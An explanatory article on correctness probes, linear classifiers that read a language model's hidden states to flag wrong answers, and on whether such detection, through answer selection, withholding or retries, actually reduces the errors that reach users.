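# Can probes that detect language model errors also reduce them?

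## Correctness probes and the finding that raised the question

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, to estimate whether that answer is right. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state falsehoods as fluently as facts, so the text gives a reader little warning of errors. Since 2022, several research groups have found that a simple classifier can often separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones using only the activations. Sometimes it can even identify the right answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong.

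Someone who can detect a model's wrong answers could withhold them, replace them, or train the model not to give them. Whether detection can reduce errors in this way is still an open question. It took its present form in October 2024 with *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a paper that later appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose among answers that a model had sampled. This raised accuracy on most of their tests, but they declined to propose the method as a way of reducing errors. Understanding their experiments requires some idea of what a hidden state is, what a probe does with it, and how researchers score the result.

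### From text to hidden states and back to text

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions, so by the middle of the stack, the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

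OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b each have roughly seven billion parameters and 32 layers. Each layer produces 4,096 of these numbers per token, for a total of about 131,000 in each model.

The model's last set of weights converts the hidden state over the final token into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, where the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

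A language model does not go back to revise a token after generating it. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give an example of how this can lead to a false sentence. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a plausible choice, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. But few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. Azaria and Mitchell also point out that the probability of a true statement may be split among many wordings while a false one has a single likely wording, and that random sampling sometimes picks a bad token. For these three reasons, a model can write a false sentence even when its activations contain information that would mark the finished sentence as false.

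### The probe

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It takes a hidden state h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w · h + b equals 0, p is 0.5; at 2 it is about 0.88 and at −2 about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, training means finding 4,097 values that give high p to examples with the label 1 and low p to examples with the label 0. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

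The name "probe" and the basic rules for using one come from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each of many layers in a network and measured how well it predicted the image's class from that layer alone. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout an object, and made sure that measuring never influenced the network. They wanted to understand networks and debug bad ones.

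A correctness probe is trained on labels that record whether the model's answer was right. To make these labels, Orgad and colleagues asked the model a question, let it answer freely, and compared its answer with the reference answer in the dataset. They labeled a match 1 and a mismatch 0. For most datasets, they counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer and no wrong alternative came earlier in the text, a rule they checked by hand. For one dataset, where the rule rejected too many good answers, they used a language model to grade the answers instead, and they dropped cases in which the model refused to answer. The labels are therefore specific to each model. If Mistral gets a question right and Llama gets it wrong, the question is labeled 1 in Mistral's training set and 0 in Llama's.

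Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case (here, a correct answer) scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*). This area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

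AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83, even though every correct answer then scores below 0.5. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which would mean, for example, that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. A good order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but telling a user how far to trust an answer also requires calibration.

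Probes for truth predate the work of Orgad and colleagues. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a direction in the hidden states without using labels, by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Using this direction to answer yes-no questions gave 71.2% accuracy on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on true and false statements from several topics and reached 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. They proposed using it to mark false statements, or to delete and regenerate them, so the idea of correcting errors with a probe is as old as the supervised truth probe. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses this design, to choose among the four options of a multiple-choice question.

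### Where in the answer the signal sits

Orgad and colleagues studied Mistral-7b, Llama3-8b, and the "instruct" version of each, which its developer had trained further to follow instructions. They used ten datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the models answered them both with and without supporting Wikipedia passages. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with the relevant page, and a set they built contains questions about who played a given character in a given film. Math contains arithmetic word problems, and IMDB contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The remaining sets test common sense and inference. One of them, Winobias, tests whether a model can tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to when a gender stereotype may suggest the wrong one ("The developer argued with the designer because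 she did not like the design").

Many earlier studies had kept answers very short or probed the hidden state at the last token. Orgad and colleagues let the models write answers of any length and asked which token to probe. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. They call such tokens the exact answer tokens, meaning those whose modification would change the answer's correctness, whatever text follows. They trained a separate probe for every layer and position. The correctness signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the answer began, peaked at the exact answer tokens, then dropped and recovered somewhat towards the end. Middle and later layers usually worked best.

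How well the probes performed depended heavily on which token they read. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on the last generated token reached an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the last token of the exact answer reached 0.85. On Math, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92.

To test whether probing the hidden states was worthwhile, Orgad and colleagues compared the probe with signals from the model's output. They took the mean, minimum and maximum of the token logits or probabilities, over either the whole answer or only the exact answer tokens. They also asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The table below compares the best of these output scores with the probe on the last exact answer token, using the full results in the appendix.

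| AUROC for detecting errors | TriviaQA: best output score | TriviaQA: probe | Winobias: best output score | Winobias: probe | Math: best output score | Math: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

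On Winobias, the output scores are not far above chance, while the probe ranks about nine pairs in ten correctly. On trivia, the probe beats the output scores by only ten points for Mistral-7b-instruct and four for Llama3-8b-instruct, and it adds nothing for the two base models. Orgad and colleagues' main-text claim that their probe outperforms the other methods across the board holds for the two instruct models and the shorter list of baselines printed there, but not for all the results in the appendix, which adds the base models and the probability scores. With Mistral-7b on the natural language inference dataset, for instance, the mean logit of the answer tokens reaches 0.93, while the best probe position reaches only 0.88.

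Two practical details also affect how well these results would carry over to real use. To locate the exact answer in open-ended responses, the researchers first searched the text for the reference answer and used a language model only when that search failed. Outside a benchmark there is no reference answer, so a model has to do all of the extraction. That seems manageable, since in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models extracted the exact answers from their own responses with success rates of 95% to 99%. The probes also need labelled training data. The researchers used 10,000 examples per task where the dataset was large enough and around 2,000 for Math, so training a probe requires known answers to a few thousand questions of the relevant kind.

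### Transfer between tasks

Needing labelled examples would be a minor burden if a probe trained once worked everywhere. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had given some reason to hope for this. It reported that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a linear direction, and that probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others.

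Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. On these new datasets, the probes mostly did little or no better than the best detector that uses only the logits, which needs no training. Most of the probes' AUROC values were above 0.5, but a logit detector also scores above 0.5. The researchers also counted the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that got everything backwards on a new dataset counted as a success.

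Probes did transfer with some success between datasets that test similar skills, both within the factual recall group (TriviaQA, HotpotQA, the film questions) and within the common-sense group (Winobias, Winogrande, natural language inference). Probes trained on TriviaQA also transferred to Math, but probes trained on Math did not transfer as well to TriviaQA, and this asymmetry remains unexplained. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model encodes truthfulness in several skill-specific ways, and they advise caution about deploying trained error detectors.

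This does not quite refute Marks and Tegmark. Their claim is about short, unambiguous statements that the model reads, and they explicitly tie it to scale. In Llama-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter version they shared one direction. Orgad and colleagues tested models with seven and eight billion parameters on answers the models had written themselves. Probes might well transfer better in a larger model, but their experiments don't show whether they would. For models of the size they tested, a probe is specific to the task it was trained on.

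### What thirty answers reveal

A single greedy answer doesn't show how consistently a model gives that answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. When Mistral-7b-instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. When asked for the one letter that appears in no US state's name, it answered Q 15 times and X 15 times. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than 20 different names and gave the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, only once.

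They then tested whether a probe on the greedy answer alone could predict which pattern a question would show. The patterns may overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA.

| Pattern over 30 samples | Definition | AUROC of the probe, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | No answer in at least half the samples | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
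| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer, each at least 5 times and at most 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 distinct answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probe does well when the model gives many different answers to the same question and poorly when it repeats one wrong answer. This is a problem for reducing errors on trivia, because sampling a few times already reveals inconsistent answers but can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a confident correct answer. The weakness depends partly on the dataset. For consistently incorrect answers, the same kind of probe reached 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias and 0.69 to 0.91 on Math.

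### Choosing one answer out of thirty

The results so far compare answers to different questions, so a probe could reach a high AUROC merely by recognising hard questions, which would not help correct errors. It would give low scores to answers to hard questions, which are mostly wrong, and high scores to answers to easy ones, which are mostly right. There is a hint of this in the results for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, where a probe on the last token of the *question*, before the model has begun its answer, already reaches an AUROC of 0.76. Such a probe cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question, such as Blaenavon and Caerleon.

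The selection experiment tests that harder ability. On TriviaQA, Math and Winobias, Orgad and colleagues scored the 30 sampled answers to each question with the correctness probe for that task and kept the highest-scoring answer. They compared the accuracy of this method with that of greedy decoding, a random pick from the 30, and majority vote, which keeps the most frequent answer. These are the overall results from the appendix, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

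| Dataset and model | Greedy | Random | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7b | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8b | 66 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7b-instruct | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8b-instruct | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Math, Mistral-7b | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| Math, Llama3-8b | 30 | 47 | 62 | 70 |
| Math, Mistral-7b-instruct | 55 | 52 | 57 | 70 |
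| Math, Llama3-8b-instruct | 89 | 87 | 91 | 91 |
| Winobias, Mistral-7b | 69 | 58 | 62 | 83 |
| Winobias, Llama3-8b | 73 | 61 | 66 | 84 |
| Winobias, Mistral-7b-instruct | 77 | 77 | 77 | 79 |
| Winobias, Llama3-8b-instruct | 75 | 74 | 76 | 83 |

The probe beats greedy decoding in eleven of twelve cases, sometimes by a wide margin. On Math, it raises Mistral-7b's accuracy from 25% to 60%. Most of that gain has little to do with the hidden states. The base models' greedy answers on Math are less accurate than answers picked at random, and majority vote, which needs no training labels or access to the model's internals, already brings Mistral-7b to 49%. Majority vote is also a fairer baseline than greedy decoding because it uses the same 30 generations per question as the probe.

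The probe beats the better of greedy decoding and majority vote by 2 to 14 points in nine of the twelve rows, ties it in two and trails it by 3 points in one. The gains are largest on Winobias and Math. On trivia, the differences range from −3 to +4 points. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, accuracy rises from 67% to 71%, which is about one-eighth fewer errors.

The more striking results, which made the paper widely known, come from splitting the questions by error type. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, some questions have one wrong answer in at least half of the samples and the right answer in at least one. Greedy decoding gets 11% of these right, and selection by the probe gets 53%. Where a right and a wrong answer compete, accuracy rises from 32% to 78%. Where the model gives many different answers, including the right one, it rises from 23% to 56%. (The main text lists this last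 gain under the subtype in which no sample is correct. That must be a mistake, since there would be no correct answer to select, and the appendix lists it under the right subtype.) On Math, accuracy on the mostly incorrect questions rises from 10% to 82%. The probe also succeeded on the Blaenavon question, where it gave the top score to the single correct answer among 29 wrong ones.

On questions the model mostly answers correctly, the probe can gain little and may lose some correct answers. Greedy decoding scores 88% there, the probe 89% and majority vote 99%. The definitions of the categories explain much of this. Majority vote must score close to 100% on questions where the right answer fills at least half of the samples, and exactly 0% where a wrong answer does. Sorting questions into these categories also requires the reference answers, so someone running a model on new questions can't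 apply the probe only where it helps. The gains of 30 to 40 points are therefore evidence about the model, while the overall rows show the accuracy a user would get. Mistral-7b on TriviaQA is the case where the losses outweigh the gains. The probe corrects some of the mostly incorrect questions but loses 9% of the mostly correct ones, and it scores below majority vote overall.

Even with that discount, the experiment shows that in a fair number of cases a linear classifier can use the model's hidden states to distinguish a rare correct answer from a frequent wrong answer to the same question. Detection alone could not have shown this. Orgad and colleagues describe the result as a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it outputs. They suggest that training on likely text may favour the likely answer over the true one. The phenomenon is now called "hidden knowledge", and Gekhman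 and colleagues formally defined it in 2025.

### The authors' two reservations

Orgad and colleagues write that selection by the probe, despite these gains, is "not proposed here as an error mitigation strategy but rather as a diagnostic tool". They ran the experiment to compare the model's internal signal with its behaviour. If choosing by the probe had left accuracy unchanged, they would have concluded that the two agree.

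Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) don't keep to this position throughout *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. In the next sentence, they suggest that further research could use the knowledge already in the models to reduce errors significantly. In an appendix with practical guidance, they recommend building the probe into the pipeline for a specific task and using its score to warn users about unreliable outputs. For consistently incorrect errors, they recommend resampling and choosing the answer that the probe ranks highest, which is the procedure the main text calls diagnostic. In an abstract on Google Research's site, they present selection as a result in its own right that beats other ways of returning an answer. They seem to have believed that the signal could reduce errors, but knew they had not shown this well enough to justify recommending the method. They tested it on three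 datasets with clear reference answers, used a probe trained on the same task each time, and left open-ended tasks to later work.

Orgad and colleagues also caution that their approach is restricted to open-source models, because a probe needs the hidden states. Strictly, it requires access to the weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model and which the company behind a closed model already has. A customer who receives only text from the closed model cannot run a probe, but can still take a majority vote over 30 answers.

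## Diagnostic use and corrective use

In diagnostic use, someone uses a probe to learn about the model, and users get the same answers as before. In corrective use, someone uses the probe's score, or its direction in the hidden states, to reduce the errors that reach users. Orgad, Toker and colleagues called selection by the probe a diagnostic tool, which describes their own use of it, since no users received the answers it picked. A company that drew the same thirty samples, ran the same probe and sent the top-scoring answer to a customer would be using it correctively.

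A good detection score, such as a high AUROC, measures how well a probe classifies answers and does not show that using it to correct errors will work. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) distinguishes steps that rewrite answers from checkers that only return a verdict. A rewriting step has a correction rate and a corruption rate, measured by grading the same answers before and after. A verdict-only checker has false positives and false negatives but changes no answers, so Reitich treats this kind of checking as a classification diagnostic.

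### Three hard cases

Sending answers with low probe scores to a human reviewer is a corrective use if the reviewer can replace them before delivery, even though the replacement comes from the reviewer. If the reviewer instead reads them a month later to learn where the model fails, the use is diagnostic, even if the developer then fixes the model by other means. A warning label shown next to the answer is harder to classify because the wrong answer still reaches the user, who may ignore the warning. The label's purpose is corrective, but only a comparison of users' decisions with and without it could show that it works.

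Corrective use also includes systems that decline to answer when the probe's score is low, because declining keeps errors from reaching the user. The word "corrective" is arguably a poor fit here, since the user still has no answer. That is a reason to count withheld errors separately from corrected ones.

Using a probe to choose among a model's sampled answers is corrective when the system returns the chosen answer. Unlike declining to answer, this can replace a wrong answer with a right one if at least one of the samples is right.

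"Diagnostic" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) call the error signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects the quality of the model's computation without causing it. They compare it to a thermometer, which can't cure a fever. A signal with no causal role in the model could still be good enough for withholding or selecting answers. Whether the signal is causal matters only for methods that change the hidden states.

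### Fewer wrong answers or more right ones

Researchers use "error mitigation" to mean both delivering fewer wrong answers and delivering more right ones. A system can do the first without the second, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. A probe flags 60% of the wrong answers (180) and 15% of the right ones (105). If the system withholds all 285 flagged answers, it delivers 715, of which 120 are wrong. The error rate among delivered answers falls from 30% to 16.8%, but the number of right answers delivered also falls, from 700 to 595.

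Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one does harm c, and no answer is worth 0, then withholding prevents 180c of harm and loses 105 of value. It is worthwhile when c is greater than 105/180, or about 0.58. For a question about a drug dose, c is probably far above that. For a film suggestion, it may be below. An error rate among delivered answers therefore means little without the share of questions answered, since a system that never answers makes no errors.

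### What a verdict of "wrong" leaves out

To give more right answers, a system must replace its wrong ones, and a correctness probe does not supply the replacements. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If a probe reliably marks an answer wrong on a question with K equally likely options, K − 1 options remain, and identifying the right one takes another log₂(K − 1) bits. That is 0 bits for two options, about 1.6 for four and about 5.6 for fifty. A question such as who wrote a certain novel has thousands of possible answers, so it can take even more.

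Data transmission has the same limit. A parity bit is an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a message even. If one bit flips in transit, the receiver can detect the error but can't tell which bit flipped, so it requests the message again. This works because the sender still has the correct message, whereas a language model that has answered wrongly may not have the correct answer.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested how well models correct their errors when they are reliably told which answers are wrong. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 mathematical reasoning questions with four options, told each model whether its first answer was correct, and let it answer again without revealing the right option. Guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3% of a model's errors. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large fixed about 17%, GPT-4o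 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. So two of the five models did worse than guessing, even with perfect error detection. The feedback did raise accuracy for all five compared with unaided reflection, partly because the models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, but a real probe's feedback would sometimes be wrong.

The argument doesn't apply when there are only two options, because ruling out one answer leaves the other. The system can flip every flagged answer. In the example, this would fix 180 answers and break 105, a net gain of 75. Winobias, where a pronoun refers to one of two professions, is close to this case. So is the task in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). It is to sort hazardous cases from benign ones, so a probe for hazard already gives an answer.

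An error probe predicts only whether an answer is wrong, but the model's hidden states may also contain information about the correct answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict the correct answer and tested on trials where the model had chosen the wrong one. With about 50 candidates, it was right 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Such a probe needs a fixed list of candidates, which a researcher has in a controlled task but the operator of a general chatbot does not. For open questions, the replacement answer has to come from another sample, another model, a person, or a second attempt by the same model.

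### When a second attempt pays

Suppose a probe flags 180 wrong answers and 105 right ones, and the system asks the model to retry each flagged answer. If the retries fix 20% of the wrong answers and break 10% of the right ones, the system gains 36 right answers and loses 10.5, for a net gain of 25.5. If they break 40% of the right ones instead, it loses 42, for a net loss of 6.

To find the break-even point, let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, t the share of wrong answers that the probe flags, and u the share of right answers that it flags. Let f be the fix rate among flagged errors and b the break rate among flagged right answers. Then

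change in accuracy = (1 − a) · t · f − a · u · b.

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. The retry gains when

t/u > [a/(1 − a)] · [b/f].

In the example, t/u is 0.60/0.15 = 4. The right side is 1.17 when the retry breaks 10% of the flagged right answers and 4.67 when it breaks 40%, so the retry raises accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second. At a fix rate of 20%, the gains and losses cancel when the retry breaks about 34% of those answers. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) derives this condition for retries triggered by a model's low confidence, and the algebra is the same when a probe triggers them.

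Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, give a version that is easier to apply. They work with the individual facts an answer must contain, but the rule also applies to whole answers. Revising a group of answers raises accuracy when the share of wrong ones exceeds b/(f + b). Of the 285 flagged answers, 63% are wrong. The threshold is 33% for the gentler retry and 67% for the harsher one, so the harsher retry lowers accuracy even though most of the flagged answers are wrong.

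The table compares the options for the same 1,000 answers. The perfect reviewer corrects every flagged error and leaves every right answer alone.

| Action | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Error rate among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 700 | 300 | 30.0% |
| Withhold flagged answers | 595 | 120 | 16.8% |
| Send flagged answers to a perfect reviewer | 880 | 120 | 12.0% |
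| Flip flagged answers (two options only) | 775 | 225 | 22.5% |
| Retry flagged answers, fix 20%, break 10% | 725.5 | 274.5 | 27.5% |
| Retry flagged answers, fix 20%, break 40% | 694 | 306 | 30.6% |
| Retry all answers, fix 20%, break 10% | 690 | 310 | 31.0% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for using a probe with retries. Without a probe, the gentler retry loses 10 answers, because it puts all 700 right answers at risk. When a probe limits the same retry to flagged answers, it gains about 25. The probe helps only by selecting which answers to retry. However, this gain takes 285 retries, or about eleven for each additional right answer.

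This gain shrinks as the model improves. When a system revises everything, t and u are both 1, and the fix rate must exceed the break rate multiplied by a/(1 − a) for accuracy to improve. Reitich points out that this multiplier is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 at 95%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. The probe in the example raises the accuracy at which revision stops helping, but only to about 89% when combined with the gentler retry. At 95%, the combination would fix 6 answers in 1,000 and break about 14.

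A stricter threshold on the probe's score may help, since it usually raises t/u. But it also flags fewer answers, so the possible gain shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues therefore count a retry policy as worthwhile only if it adds at least one percentage point of accuracy. An AUROC can't show whether retrying improves accuracy, because the gain depends on the chosen threshold, f and b, and an AUROC includes none of these.

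The fix and break rates also have to be measured on the flagged answers, which may be easier or harder to repair than the rest, using the model that will revise them. In *Diagnosis Is Not a Policy*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models longer extracts from financial reports and asked the same 1,147 questions again. This fixed 49 answers and broke 115 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, but fixed 57 and broke 36 for one with 27 billion. The experiment did not use a probe, but the result would apply to one, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not determine what to do about it, and an action that works for one model may harm another.

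### Five premises

The argument from "the error can be detected" to "the error can be reduced" can now be set out in full. It has five premises:

1. The signal concerns the correctness of this particular answer, and not only the difficulty of the question.
2. The signal adds to what the model's output already shows.
3. Some action based on the signal fixes more than it breaks.
4. The signal holds on the tasks that the system meets in use.
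5. The person who wants to use the method can read the model's internals.

If all five premises are true, that person can deliver fewer errors with a probe than without one. Most papers on correctness probes report an AUROC on held-out questions from the training task, which is partial evidence for the first premise but little evidence about the others.

How much each premise matters depends on the use. A signal that only recognises hard questions can't help choose among thirty answers to the same question, but it can work well for deciding when to withhold an answer. Withholding doesn't correct any answers, so the condition "fixes more than it breaks" also needs adjusting to compare the harm of the errors removed with the value of the right answers lost.

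The second premise is that the probe adds information beyond what the outputs provide. If output probabilities or a majority vote already give the same warning, using it can still reduce errors, but hidden states are unnecessary. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states improved on output-side signals by 0.002 to 0.06 AUROC, with the smallest gains on the task where the probe did best on its own. The benefit can also depend on which answers are compared. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated two answers to the same question.

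Diagnostic use requires much less than corrective use. A researcher who wants to know whether a model encodes the right answer needs the first premise to hold and access to an open-weight model. The probe doesn't have to work on future customer questions, and retries don't have to correct more errors than they introduce.

### What makes interpretability actionable

In May 2026, Hadas Orgad, first author of the 2024 paper, returned to practical use, this time for interpretability as a whole, the study of how models work internally. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field mainly lacks criteria for judging whether its findings are useful, rather than new methods. It calls a work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action, in this sense, is a decision that people would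 not have made without the insight.

They grade actionability on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a work specifies the action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well experiments support the action's usefulness. On these scales, the 2024 advice to resample and use the probe to choose an answer is concrete and has some validation from three datasets. The advice to show users a warning is fairly concrete but hasn't been tested on users.

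Their category of actionable work is wider than corrective use. Besides changing a model's output, it includes helping people decide when to trust or override an answer, routing a question to another system, designing new architectures and writing regulation. A purely diagnostic finding can be actionable if it leads a developer to change the training data. They also accept that exploratory work with no immediate use has value, so they do not ask every probing study to reduce errors.

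Orgad, Barez and colleagues group the obstacles under incentives, methods and deployment. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, or compare interpretability methods only with each other. When researchers do include prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, these often steer models better. Few practitioners outside research have the expertise to use interpretability tools. Most methods also assume open weights, but safety concerns centre on powerful models that are often proprietary.

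Several of these obstacles match premises of the argument for corrective use. Missing baselines leave it unclear whether a probe provides information beyond what the output already shows, simplified tasks leave transfer to real use untested, and closed weights prevent most users from accessing the hidden states. The position paper does not list the risk of breaking right answers as an obstacle. Its evaluation criteria address that risk only indirectly, by recommending a check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. That check is too narrow for a correctness probe, because the most likely damage is to right answers on the task the probe is meant to improve.

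## What a correctness probe may be reading

Two of the five premises concern the signal itself. One is that it reflects whether the particular answer is correct, and the other is that it holds on the tasks a system is used for. A high AUROC on held-out questions does not establish either premise, because training finds whatever direction in the hidden states best separates right from wrong answers in one dataset. If the wrong answers in that dataset tend to concern obscure people, or to follow prompts in an unusual format, a direction for obscurity or format may separate them from the right answers nearly as well as a direction for correctness. A probe that uses such a direction will stop working on data without that pattern.

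### Information a model contains and information it uses

Suppose a hidden state consisted of only two numbers, x and y. The model's last layer uses only x, and outputs "Paris" when x is positive and "Lyon" when it is negative. The number y is left over from an earlier layer. It equals 1 when the prompt contains JSON, a format for structured data, and −1 when the prompt is plain text. Suppose the model gets 90% of plain prompts right but only 20% of JSON prompts. With equal numbers of each, a probe that uses only y to predict whether an answer is correct reaches an AUROC of 0.85. Such a probe could help decide which answers to withhold, as long as the model keeps making more errors on JSON prompts. But changing y would change the probe's score without changing the model's answer.

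A probe's accuracy shows that a property correlates with a model's hidden states, but not that the model relies on it, as Yonatan Belinkov explains in his survey *Probing Classifiers* (2022). Elazar and colleagues tested reliance directly in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They took BERT, an early language model, and removed from its hidden states the directions from which a linear probe could read a property such as a word's part of speech. Then they measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much removing it changed those predictions.

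A probe might also learn the task itself instead of reading what the model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words, so Hewitt and Liang judged probes by how much better they did on the real task than on the random one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran a related check on truth probes. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 with the real weights. So the probes depend on something the model learned in training, but this check can't show that it is truth.

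More recently, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether the directions found by truth probes also affect what the same models write. They pushed hidden states along each direction just before the word that makes a statement true or false, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random one. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.16 for the simplest probe, which takes the difference between the average true and average false statement, and 0.44 for a more elaborate probe of their own. A third probe scored 0.41 but classified statements from other datasets poorly, so its direction influences what the model writes without reliably indicating what is true.

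Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found an even sharper separation between what controls a model's verdict and what predicts whether that verdict is right. They asked coding models to judge their own programs with a single Yes or No, and searched for a small part of the hidden state that controls this verdict. To test this, they copied that part from one run into another and checked whether the verdict carried over. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, copying just six dimensions produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases. But a probe confined to those six dimensions could barely predict whether the verdict was right when the programming language changed (AUROC 0.52 to 0.58). This makes sense, since the part that controls the verdict has to produce the word "Yes" whether or not that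 answer is correct.

### Recall instead of truth

A signal can come from the model's real work on a question and still be about something other than correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge about the subject. A model that places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago is wrong, but the answer draws on a strong association between the man and the city. A model that has no information on one Brenda Johnston and places her birth in Portland is guessing, and her name has little influence on the guess. (Their example of a correct answer based on the Chicago association is that Obama studied there. He taught there and studied elsewhere, so the example is itself an error of the kind they describe.)

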